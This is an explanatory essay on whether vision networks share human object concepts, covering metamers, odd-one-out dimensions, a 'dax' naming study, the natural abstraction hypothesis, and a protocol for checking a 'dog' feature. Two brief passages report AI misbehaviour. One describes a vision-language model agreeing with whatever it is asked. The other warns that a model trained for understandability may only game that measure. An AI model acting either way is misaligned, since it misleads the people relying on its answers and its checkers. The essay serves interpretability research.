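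An overall agreement score doesn't show which properties of the pictures produced it. In *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025) therefore searched for a short list of properties, or dimensions, that could predict the choices. Each object gets a weight of zero or more on each dimension, and most of its weights are close to zero. They found 68 dimensions in the human choices and 70 in those of VGG-16, the older CNN.

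Many of VGG-16's dimensions looked like those derived from people's judgments. The network had dimensions for food and technology as well as for round, boxy and tube-shaped things. But two raters, who didn't know which dimensions came from people, classed most of the human ones as semantic, meaning that they concern what a thing is or what it is for. They classed far more of VGG-16's as visual, or as a mix of visual and semantic. Four other networks showed the same tendency, though it was weaker in CLIP.

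Even the dimensions that matched best differed. People's animal dimension covered animals consistently, but the closest one in VGG-16 gave low weights to some animals and high weights to cages and wire mesh, perhaps because animals often appear behind them in photographs. Mahner and colleagues had first examined VGG-16's dimensions with the usual tools, such as maps of the influential image regions and artificial images generated to maximize a dimension, and the dimensions had looked coherent. The researchers found the mismatch only when they looked for pictures that scored high for people and low for the network, or the reverse.

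People's judgments and VGG-16's had an overall correlation of 0.55. In a sizeable share of cases, they made the same choice for different reasons. For example, the network might pair two animals because they have similar colours, while people pair them because both are animals.

In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, Du, Fu and colleagues (2024) ran the same task on two early chatbot models. They gave Gemini Pro Vision 1.0 the pictures and GPT-3.5 short descriptions of the objects. Both models had dimensions for animals, food, electronics and transport, as people did. The dimensions found only in people included white, red, black, tubular, grid-like and spherical. Those found only in the models were often narrow categories, such as headwear, livestock and frozen treats.

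The chatbots seem to have given too little weight to some visual properties, which is almost the reverse of the problem with image classifiers such as VGG-16. Gemini did have dimensions for flatness, elongation and colour, however. The match with people also depends on how researchers obtain a model's judgments. For Qwen2-VL, a small vision-language model, the correlation with people's judgments was 0.70 when researchers asked it for the odd one out and 0.42 when they compared its embeddings.

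GPT-3.5's results also show how little this task depends on vision. Du and colleagues used the dimensions to sort objects into 18 categories. They placed 83% of the objects correctly with GPT-3.5's dimensions, 78% with Gemini's and 87% with people's. GPT-3.5 came closer to people than Gemini did, even though only Gemini saw the pictures, so agreement on similarity can come largely from general knowledge about objects such as wolves and lizards.

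*Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition* (2026) names 66 human dimensions, including "animal-related", "textile", "red", "long or thin" and "tools or elongated". These mostly describe kinds, materials, colours and simple forms. A wolf with its legs attached to its back would still be animal-related, and a network could probably give it a high weight on that dimension from its fur. A network could therefore agree closely with people on the odd one out and still fail the second requirement, which is to depend on how the parts are arranged.

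### Pictures that only the network recognises

Error consistency and similarity judgments both use pictures that researchers chose in advance. If a network responds the same way to a wolf and some strange pattern, neither comparison will reveal this unless the pattern is in the set. Researchers can use metamers to search for such patterns. In colour vision, metamers are physically different lights that look identical. A model metamer is a picture that differs from a photograph but produces nearly the same activity at some stage of a network.

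Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, made them as follows:

1. Show the network a photograph of, say, a wolf and record the activity at one stage.
2. Start a new picture from random noise and record its activity at the same stage.
3. Change the pixels slightly to reduce the difference between the two, leaving the network's weights alone.
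4. Repeat until the activities match, then show the new picture to people.

The researchers kept a metamer only if the network gave it the same label as the original photograph and the network's activity was far more similar for those two images than for random pairs of photographs. In a network where each stage feeds only the next, matching the activity at one stage also matches it at every later stage. If the network discards only what people also disregard, people should still see a wolf in the metamer of a wolf photograph.

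People chose one of 16 categories for each metamer. They did well with metamers from a network's early stages, because these looked much like the original photographs. Recognition fell from stage to stage and was close to chance at the last ones, where many of the pictures looked like noise. This happened with all ten standard networks in the first two experiments, including some trained on very large datasets. People did no better with final-stage metamers from networks trained without labels.

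Training on stylised photographs raises shape bias, but it didn't help here or on the anagram test. Adversarial training did make late-stage metamers easier to recognise, but they were still much harder than ordinary photographs. This is slightly surprising because Kim and colleagues found that strong adversarial training made a ResNet-50 worse at recognising both shape and texture from separate cues. But their test measures which objects a network can still name, while the metamer test measures which images it treats as equivalent to those objects.

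Other networks usually couldn't recognise a standard network's late-stage metamers, and the metamers they could recognise tended to be ones that people also recognised. Each network therefore seems to have its own set of patterns that it classifies as a wolf. People might have such sets too, but checking in the same way would require access to every response in the brain. Feather and colleagues reply that several changes to training and architecture reduced the networks' idiosyncrasies, so a recognition system doesn't need to have them to this degree.

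A wolf metamer that looks like noise has no visible ears, muzzle or legs, in any arrangement. The activity that leads to the label "wolf" can therefore occur without any wolf form that people can see. The network may still use form in ordinary photographs, where the metamer's peculiar patterns may never occur. Passing the test would prove even less, because a network that only copied its input from stage to stage would pass perfectly. Its only metamer for a photograph would be the photograph itself.

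Later work suggests that whether metamers are recognisable depends partly on how researchers search for them. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) confirmed that late-stage metamers of single networks are unrecognisable. But when the search switched between several CNNs every few steps, so that one picture had to be a metamer for all of them, it could produce natural-looking, recognisable pictures. This fits the idea that the noise in single-network metamers reflects the quirks of individual networks, and that what the networks have in common is closer to what people see.

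*Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) used a search that doesn't follow the network's gradients (the calculated effects of each pixel on the network's activity). For standard networks, the late-stage pictures it found were further from the original photographs than metamers are, yet other networks recognised them far more often than metamers. The pictures that are equivalent for a network evidently include recognisable ones that Feather and colleagues' method tends to miss. But the unrecognisable ones still exist, and they are enough to show that the networks differ from people.

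*MAME* uses people's responses to guide a program as it generates pictures. It found that a CNN's higher-level features matched human perception better than its low-level ones. This seems to contradict the earlier result, in which the late stages did worst, but that study asked people to name metamers only after they were finished.

### Would you still call this a dax?

Tür, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *Would you still call this Dax?*, gave vision-language models and adults a task much like the children's dax test. They used an image generator to make 90 objects and gave each one a made-up name. Thirty objects were familiar (such as a chair or a camel), thirty combined familiar things (such as a boar and a toaster), and thirty resembled nothing that exists.

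The researchers then altered every object in 11 ways, in up to 20 steps. Some changes affected only the picture, such as noise, pixelation or a colour shift. Others gave the object a new texture, put it in an unsuitable place, deformed its shape, or added or removed parts. The models and 30 people saw the original beside an altered version and rated from 1 to 7 whether both could have the same name. Each of 800 pairs received three human ratings.

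Broadly the same changes had the largest effects on human and model ratings. Adding and removing parts lowered the ratings fastest, followed by deforming the shape and roughening the drawing style. Changing the colour or background had little effect on most models. Human and model ratings were also correlated for each model and type of change, with coefficients from about 0.69 to 0.93.

People and models disagreed about when an altered object should lose its name. Halfway through the steps, people's average rating for objects with parts removed or shapes deformed was below 3, meaning they rejected the name. Most models' ratings were still between 4 (neutral) and 6 (agree). A correlation can't show this difference. If people rate three altered objects 6, 4 and 2 and a model rates them 7, 6 and 5, the ranking is identical, but the model still accepts the name "dax" for the third object, which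 people reject.

Part of the reason may be that models tend to agree with whatever they are asked. Tür and colleagues showed one of the five, Qwen2-VL, 1,000 pairs of completely different objects and asked whether both could have the same name. Its most common answer was 3, and it answered 6 in 30% of cases. The researchers assume that any person would answer 1 or 2, though they didn't test this. A high rating from this model is therefore weak evidence that it judged two pictures to show the same kind of object. The five models, which include GPT-4o Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, are also small or fairly old by late 2026.

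The ratings suggest that models, like people, respond more to an object's structure than to its surface. But removing a leg changes the outline, the number of parts and their layout at once, and none of the 11 changes only rearranges the parts. The researchers also checked 100 of the pictures by hand and found that 18 were noisy or wrong.

By the last step, people rated altered versions of the new objects about two points lower than altered versions of familiar ones, while the models' ratings hardly depended on familiarity. Tür and colleagues connect this with the psychological theory that people believe familiar kinds have a hidden nature that survives changes in appearance. On this theory, people still consider a camel without its hump a camel, but they have no such belief about a new object like a dax. The models seem to have mostly judged how similar the two pictures looked.

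## What the gaps mean for checking an AI's concepts

Tür and colleagues asked when people and models would give two objects the same name. Researchers face a similar question when they name a feature inside a model. If the feature is active on photographs of dogs, they may call it the "dog" feature, and anyone who later uses it to predict or control the model relies on that name.

### The argument

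1. People who inspect a model attach human words, such as "dog", to its internal features.
2. They justify the word by agreement on the inputs they tested: the feature is active when people see a dog and inactive when they don't.
3. A feature that adds up dog parts and a feature that represents whole dogs would agree on nearly all ordinary photographs.
4. So agreement on ordinary photographs doesn't show that the feature represents what people mean by "dog".

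The second premise doesn't hold for every label. For the car detector in InceptionV1, for example, researchers also traced how windows and wheels feed into the unit. There is good evidence for the third premise. Two ViTs of the same size differed by one point in ImageNet accuracy but by 54 points in Configural Shape Score. The conclusion leaves open whether the feature represents whole dogs.

### What a thousand photographs can establish

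Suppose a researcher compares the feature with people's answers on 1,000 random photographs and finds no disagreement. If the true rate of disagreement is p, the chance of this result is

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰

If the true rate of disagreement were 0.3%, the chance of finding none in 1,000 photographs would be about 5%, so a researcher who finds none can rule out higher rates with 95% confidence. For n photographs without a disagreement, the upper limit on the rate is roughly 3/n.

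That limit applies only to photographs from the same source. Suppose one photograph in a million shows a jumble of dog parts, and the feature is wrong about every one of them. The researcher would need about three million random photographs for a 95% chance of seeing one, but would find the problem in an afternoon by making twenty jumbles and testing the feature on them.

Random photographs are also weak evidence for choosing between the two hypotheses. Suppose a whole-dog feature would agree with people on 99.99% of ordinary photographs, and a feature that adds up parts would agree on 99.9%. A thousand agreements in a row are then only about 2.5 times as likely under the whole-dog hypothesis (0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ / 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). A single jumbled picture can be stronger evidence. If a whole-dog feature would stay inactive on it nine times out of ten and a parts feature one time in ten, an inactive feature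 is nine times as likely under the whole-dog hypothesis.

Rare inputs can matter a lot. In *Concept Alignment*, Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) mention a network that learned the word "wolf" to mean the snow behind the wolves. They also cite a self-driving Uber that killed a pedestrian, which they attribute to the system having no concept of crossing the street outside a crosswalk.

### Is agreement in use enough?

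People don't examine a friend's brain to check what she means by "dog", so perhaps a model only needs to use words as people do. Rane and colleagues set a goal of this kind, which is to make talking with an AI functionally equivalent to talking with another person.

The objection is right for narrow uses, since a program that sorts holiday photographs can rely on fur. But functional equivalence is a much stricter standard than agreement on random photographs, because it covers everything people do with a word, including the odd cases. A dog feature that stays active on a heap of dog parts fails this standard, and we can tell that without settling what a concept is.

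Rane and colleagues also discuss a thought experiment by the philosopher W. V. O. Quine. A linguist hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" while pointing at a rabbit. The word could mean "rabbit" or "undetached rabbit part", because anyone who points at a rabbit also points at its parts. Quine argued that no evidence from the speaker's behaviour could settle the meaning. The problem is easier with networks because an experimenter can detach the parts. A picture with the ears, legs and tail in the wrong places can distinguish a network that represents whole rabbits from one that represents rabbit parts, which a picture of an ordinary rabbit can't do.

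*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) calls an explanation of a network "behaviourally faithful" if it produces the same outputs as the network, and "explanatorily faithful" if its intermediate steps also match the network's. The explanation "this feature detects dogs" could be behaviourally faithful on every tested photograph without being explanatorily faithful. The intermediate steps matter because they determine what the network will do with pictures that nobody has tried.

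### People differ among themselves

It would be unfair to demand that a model's concepts match people's perfectly, because people don't share exactly the same concepts with one another. As Rane and colleagues point out, young children think that a tall, thin glass contains more liquid than a short, wide one, even after watching someone pour the same amount into both. Adults agreed with one another on only 62% of the coarse odd-one-out sets. Even parts of the human brain respond to objects much as if they were textures.

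However, human disagreement also gives us a standard for judging models. A model's answers should differ from people's about as much as people's answers differ from one another's, and on some tests they differ far more. On Alzahrani and colleagues' altered pictures, for example, people nearly always counted correctly, while the models were right only about half the time. Nearly everyone agrees on these pictures, so disagreement over borderline cases can't explain the gap.

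Rane and colleagues argue that the standard of proof should be higher for an AI than for another person, because two people already have the same kind of body and share much of their experience. This seems right, because a stranger who uses "dog" correctly ten times probably shares the concept, as almost everyone who has passed that test has shared it. Networks have no similar track record, and the results on texture and arrangement suggest that many would pass for reasons other than sharing the concept.

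### Will better models converge on human concepts?

The most hopeful objection is that the problem will go away as models improve. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, has proposed a general reason to expect this, the natural abstraction hypothesis, which he sets out in *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*. An abstraction is a summary that leaves out most of the detail about a thing but keeps what matters for predicting its effects elsewhere. A gear consists of an enormous number of atoms, but its angle of rotation is enough to predict what it does to the rest of the machine. The hypothesis has three parts:

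- Abstractability: for most physical systems, a short summary contains the information that matters far away.
- Human compatibility: these summaries are the ones that people use in everyday thought and language.
- Convergence: many different kinds of learning system arrive at roughly the same summaries.

A dog is a plausible example. Its head, legs and tail move together, so treating the animal as one thing makes it much easier for a system to predict where the tail will be next. If all three claims hold, a good enough predictor should come to represent whole dogs even if nobody trains it to.

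In *The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis: Implications and Evidence*, McDougall treats texture bias, which looks like a counterexample to the hypothesis, as a passing stage. He borrows a graph from interpretability researcher Chris Olah in which very simple models are easy to understand, stronger ones fall into a "valley of confused abstractions" because they lack the capacity for the full concepts, and models near human level become understandable again. Beyond that level, models may become harder to understand.

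McDougall thinks image classifiers are in the valley partly because they learn from still pictures, while human vision evolved with moving scenes. Someone facing a leaping tiger was probably more likely to survive by reacting to the large orange shape than by studying its fur. People also mentally turn a flat picture into a three-dimensional scene. He therefore expects models trained on video to recognise shapes better than models trained on images.

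Convolution can't be the main cause of a bias towards texture, although Wentworth adds in a comment on the post that it should favour repeating patterns such as texture. Lu and colleagues brought a CNN's shape bias close to the human level without changing its convolutions, and Burgert and colleagues dispute that CNNs favour texture.

Critics of the hypothesis also doubt that there is one set of summaries to converge on. One reader of Wentworth's post objects that languages, cultures and academic fields all produce different abstractions, although human brains are nearly identical. Wentworth answers this kind of objection by saying that people who have never seen snow may lack the concept, but they recognise snow as a thing as soon as they see it. *Abstractions are not Natural* gives the example of two identical systems, one with a colour camera and one with a black-and-white camera, where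 only the first would form a concept of blue. The essay acknowledges that this wouldn't refute the hypothesis, because the systems observe different things, but the example does show that convergence depends on what a system can observe.

Today's vision models mostly learn from photographs that people took and captions that people wrote. If their concepts resemble ours, this shared material may be the reason, and a model that learned from other sensors might not develop similar concepts. More importantly for anyone checking a model, the hypothesis is about where models end up, so even if it is true, it doesn't show whether a particular model has reached that point.

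### Does learning from video help?

The most direct test of McDougall's prediction is *Self-supervised learning of video representations from a child's perspective* (Orhan, Wang and colleagues, 2024), which used 194 hours of video from a camera on one young child's head. One ViT learned to fill in missing patches in single frames, and another of the same design learned to fill them in across clips of about four seconds. Both then received the same small set of labelled ImageNet photographs, about 25 per category.

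| Test | Lead of the video-trained model |
|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet photographs | 12 points (69% against 57%) |
| Average of 17 sets of altered pictures | 4 points (34% against 30%) |
| Stylised pictures | 12 points |
| Sketches | 9 points |
| Silhouettes | 4 points |

The video model's leads on stylised pictures and sketches are well above its average lead on altered pictures, as McDougall would expect. But it was also 12 points ahead on ordinary photographs, so it may simply have been the better model. On silhouettes, which contain no texture, its lead was only average. Another possible cause, which Orhan and colleagues point out, is that the video model had to fill in 90% of its patches and the image model only 80%.

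In *Self-supervised video pretraining yields robust and more human-aligned visual representations* (2022), Parthasarathy, Eslami and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on video and tested it on pictures that are hard to recognise without shape. The video-trained model's error consistency with people was 0.42, compared with 0.33 for a ResNet-50 trained on labels. But its training crops covered at least 40% of the frame, and larger crops raise shape bias even without video. Another video-trained model, R3M, scored only 0.05, but that result means little because R3M recognised just 13% of ordinary ImageNet photographs.

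*Latent Video Prediction for World Modeling* (Alrasheed, Yazdan Parast and colleagues, 2026) suggests that what a model has to learn from video matters more than the video itself. The researchers compared four video models of similar size on clips with noise, snow and other damage. The V-JEPA models, which predict the embeddings of missing parts of a clip, kept more of their accuracy than a model that predicts pixels. The researchers suggest that predicting pixels forces a network to use capacity on textures and lighting, but they didn't measure the models' use of shape.

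Schaumlöffel, Aubret and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Slowness in Central Vision Drives Semantic Object Learning*, used about 3,600 hours of video from head-mounted cameras. They cropped each frame around the point where the wearer was probably looking, and trained networks to give similar embeddings to frames a few seconds apart. Compared with a ResNet-50 trained on whole, separate frames, their network recognised individual objects more accurately (67% against 59%) but was no better at ImageNet categories. It also scored ten points higher on a dataset of textures. Learning from video can evidently make a network more sensitive to texture, so any shift towards shape need not come from ignoring texture.

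McDougall's remark about three dimensions has stronger support. Bonnen, Malik and Kanazawa (2026), in *Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning*, asked people and models to pick the odd one out of three pictures, two showing one object from different angles and one showing a different object. People scored 78.9 on a scale where guessing scores 0 and perfect performance scores 100. VGGT, a model trained to work out depth and camera position from several views of a scene, scored 83.0 without training on the task. DINOv2 scored only 28.5, although VGGT uses it to process its input. Part of this gap may come from the scoring, which used VGGT's confidence estimates but only the similarity of DINOv2's embeddings.

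VGGT's training data included depth and camera positions, which plain video lacks. A model that receives video also may not use the motion in it. *Time Blindness* (2025) describes clips in which every frame looks like noise and only the movement reveals a shape. People could see the shapes, but the video-language models of the time couldn't.

The prediction has some support, but networks can learn to prefer shape without video, since those of Lu and colleagues did so from still photographs alone. None of the video studies used anagrams, so they don't show whether video teaches a network how an object's parts fit together.

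### Proposals for checking concepts

Rane and colleagues argue that researchers should make sure an AI shares people's concepts before trying to give it people's values, a proposal they call concept alignment. An earlier paper, *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023), analyses how a machine that doesn't share people's concepts can go wrong when it infers what they want from what they do. Suppose a farmer drives off wolves but leaves a wolf-like husky alone. A machine that classes the husky as a wolf might conclude that the farmer tolerates some wolves. The paper proposes inferring the person's concepts and values together, so that the machine also considers whether the farmer sees the husky as a dog. In the paper's experiments, people reasoned about others in a similar way.

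The 2024 paper adds that people keep their concepts aligned by talking, noticing misunderstandings and repairing them, and that AI systems should do the same. This would help with misunderstandings that come up in conversation, but it wouldn't reveal a concept that fails only on pictures neither side has thought to discuss.

Colamonaco, Debot and colleagues (2026), in *Prototype-Grounded Concept Models for Verifiable Concept Alignment*, build the check into the model. They start from concept bottleneck models, which first predict named concepts, such as "has stripes", and then choose a label from those concepts alone. The names look reassuring, but "has stripes" might really depend on the background. The new design works as follows:

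1. A segmentation model cuts the image into parts, such as a person's hair, and hides everything else.
2. The network compares each part with a set of prototypes, which are pictures of typical parts, and picks the most similar one.
3. The part takes on the concepts listed for that prototype, such as "blond hair" and "wavy hair".
4. A classifier chooses the label from these concepts.

A table of prototypes and their concepts then defines what each word means to the model. If two prototypes are listed as red, for example, the definition is

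"red" is active = some part looks like prototype 1, or some part looks like prototype 2

People can read this table and correct it. When Colamonaco and colleagues trained a model on pictures of digits, some of them mislabeled, it learned some wrong prototypes, such as a picture of a 1 with the concept "5". Correcting the wrong entries raised concept accuracy from 92.8% to 97.8%. The design nearly matched an ordinary concept bottleneck model at naming birds (63.4% against 63.6%), but it was about three points worse at predicting the concepts for faces.

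The table mostly shifts the problem, because what counts as "looks like" still depends on a network. A prototype of a dog's head doesn't show whether a new part matches it because of the fur, the outline or the layout of the eyes and nose. The final classifier also receives a list of concepts that doesn't record where each part was, unless someone has named a concept for its position. A face with its mouth above its eyes could therefore produce the same list as a normal one.

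All these proposals assume that the right human word exists. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call a version of this assumption the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. They conjecture that people can understand the procedures networks learn when they generalise well, and argue that explaining networks from the inside is intractable otherwise. Ayonrinde has also proposed teaching people the machine's concepts instead of forcing those concepts into existing words.

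DINOv2's "elsewhere" features are a mild example of concepts we have no word for. A sentence can still describe one, such as "everywhere except the rabbit, but only if there is a rabbit". Other concepts may not fit into a sentence. McDougall warns that if human concepts aren't the natural ones for a task, training a model to be understandable may only teach it to score well on the measure of understandability. In that case, an unnamed feature is safer for a checker than one with a familiar but wrong name, because nothing about the familiar name shows that something is missing.

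### A protocol for one feature

Before testing a feature labelled "dog", for example, the checker should use ordinary photographs to decide how strong a response counts as active, and write down what each hypothesis predicts. Each test needs about 60 pictures, because if none of the 60 produces a failure, the failure rate for that kind of picture is unlikely to be above about 5%. The checker should also show the same pictures to people and count only those on which nearly all of them agree.

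| Test | Fur detector | Adds up dog parts | Represents whole dogs | If the whole-dog prediction fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silhouettes and outline drawings of dogs | inactive | active | active | withdraw "dog" |
| Sheets of dog fur | active | inactive | inactive | withdraw "dog" |
| Intact dog parts in the wrong places | active | active | inactive if people see no dog | withdraw "dog" |
| Anagrams of a dog and another animal | same for both | may differ | active only for the dog | withdraw "dog" |
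| Wolves, foxes and cats | active | active | inactive | widen the label to "dog-like animal" |
| Usual surroundings, with the dog removed | inactive | inactive | inactive | add the surroundings to the label |

The third and fourth tests each help rule out an explanation that the other leaves open. A feature might stop responding to misplaced parts only because the picture looks strange, so as a control, the checker should also cut up some dog pictures and put the pieces back in place, which leaves the same seams. Anagrams avoid this problem, but their squares cut through ears and legs, so a feature that detects only complete ears might pass. A feature that passes both tests is hard to explain as a sum of parts.

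The list omits the cue-conflict test because its score mixes too many things. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* reports that, without changing the networks, removing the conflicting texture from the background raised ordinary networks' shape bias about as much as stylised training did. Blurring the input can also bring CLIP's shape bias up to the human level. Outlines and fur sheets test each cue alone, as Kim and colleagues recommend.

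Next, the checker should switch the feature off and see whether the model stops answering "dog", then do the same with an unrelated feature of similar strength for comparison. If only switching off the "dog" feature changes the answer, the answer depends on that feature. If neither changes the answer, the label may still be accurate, but nobody should use the label to predict or control what the model does.

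A feature can represent the category "dog" without distinguishing one dog from another. To label a feature "this dog", a checker also needs to test it on two overlapping dogs of the same breed, comparing pairs of patches from one dog with equally distant pairs that have one patch from each dog. A feature that fails this test could still be labeled "dog", but not "this dog".

Finally, a program should search for the pictures that activate the feature most strongly, and people should try to name what they show. If people see sheets of fur or piles of ears, the checker has grounds to withdraw the label. Pictures that look like noise are harder to judge, because every standard network that Feather and colleagues tested responded to some unrecognisable pictures as if they were familiar objects. If noise were enough to withdraw a label, hardly any labels would remain. The checker can instead limit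 the label to the kinds of picture on which the feature has passed its tests, and treat any picture designed to fool the model as untested.
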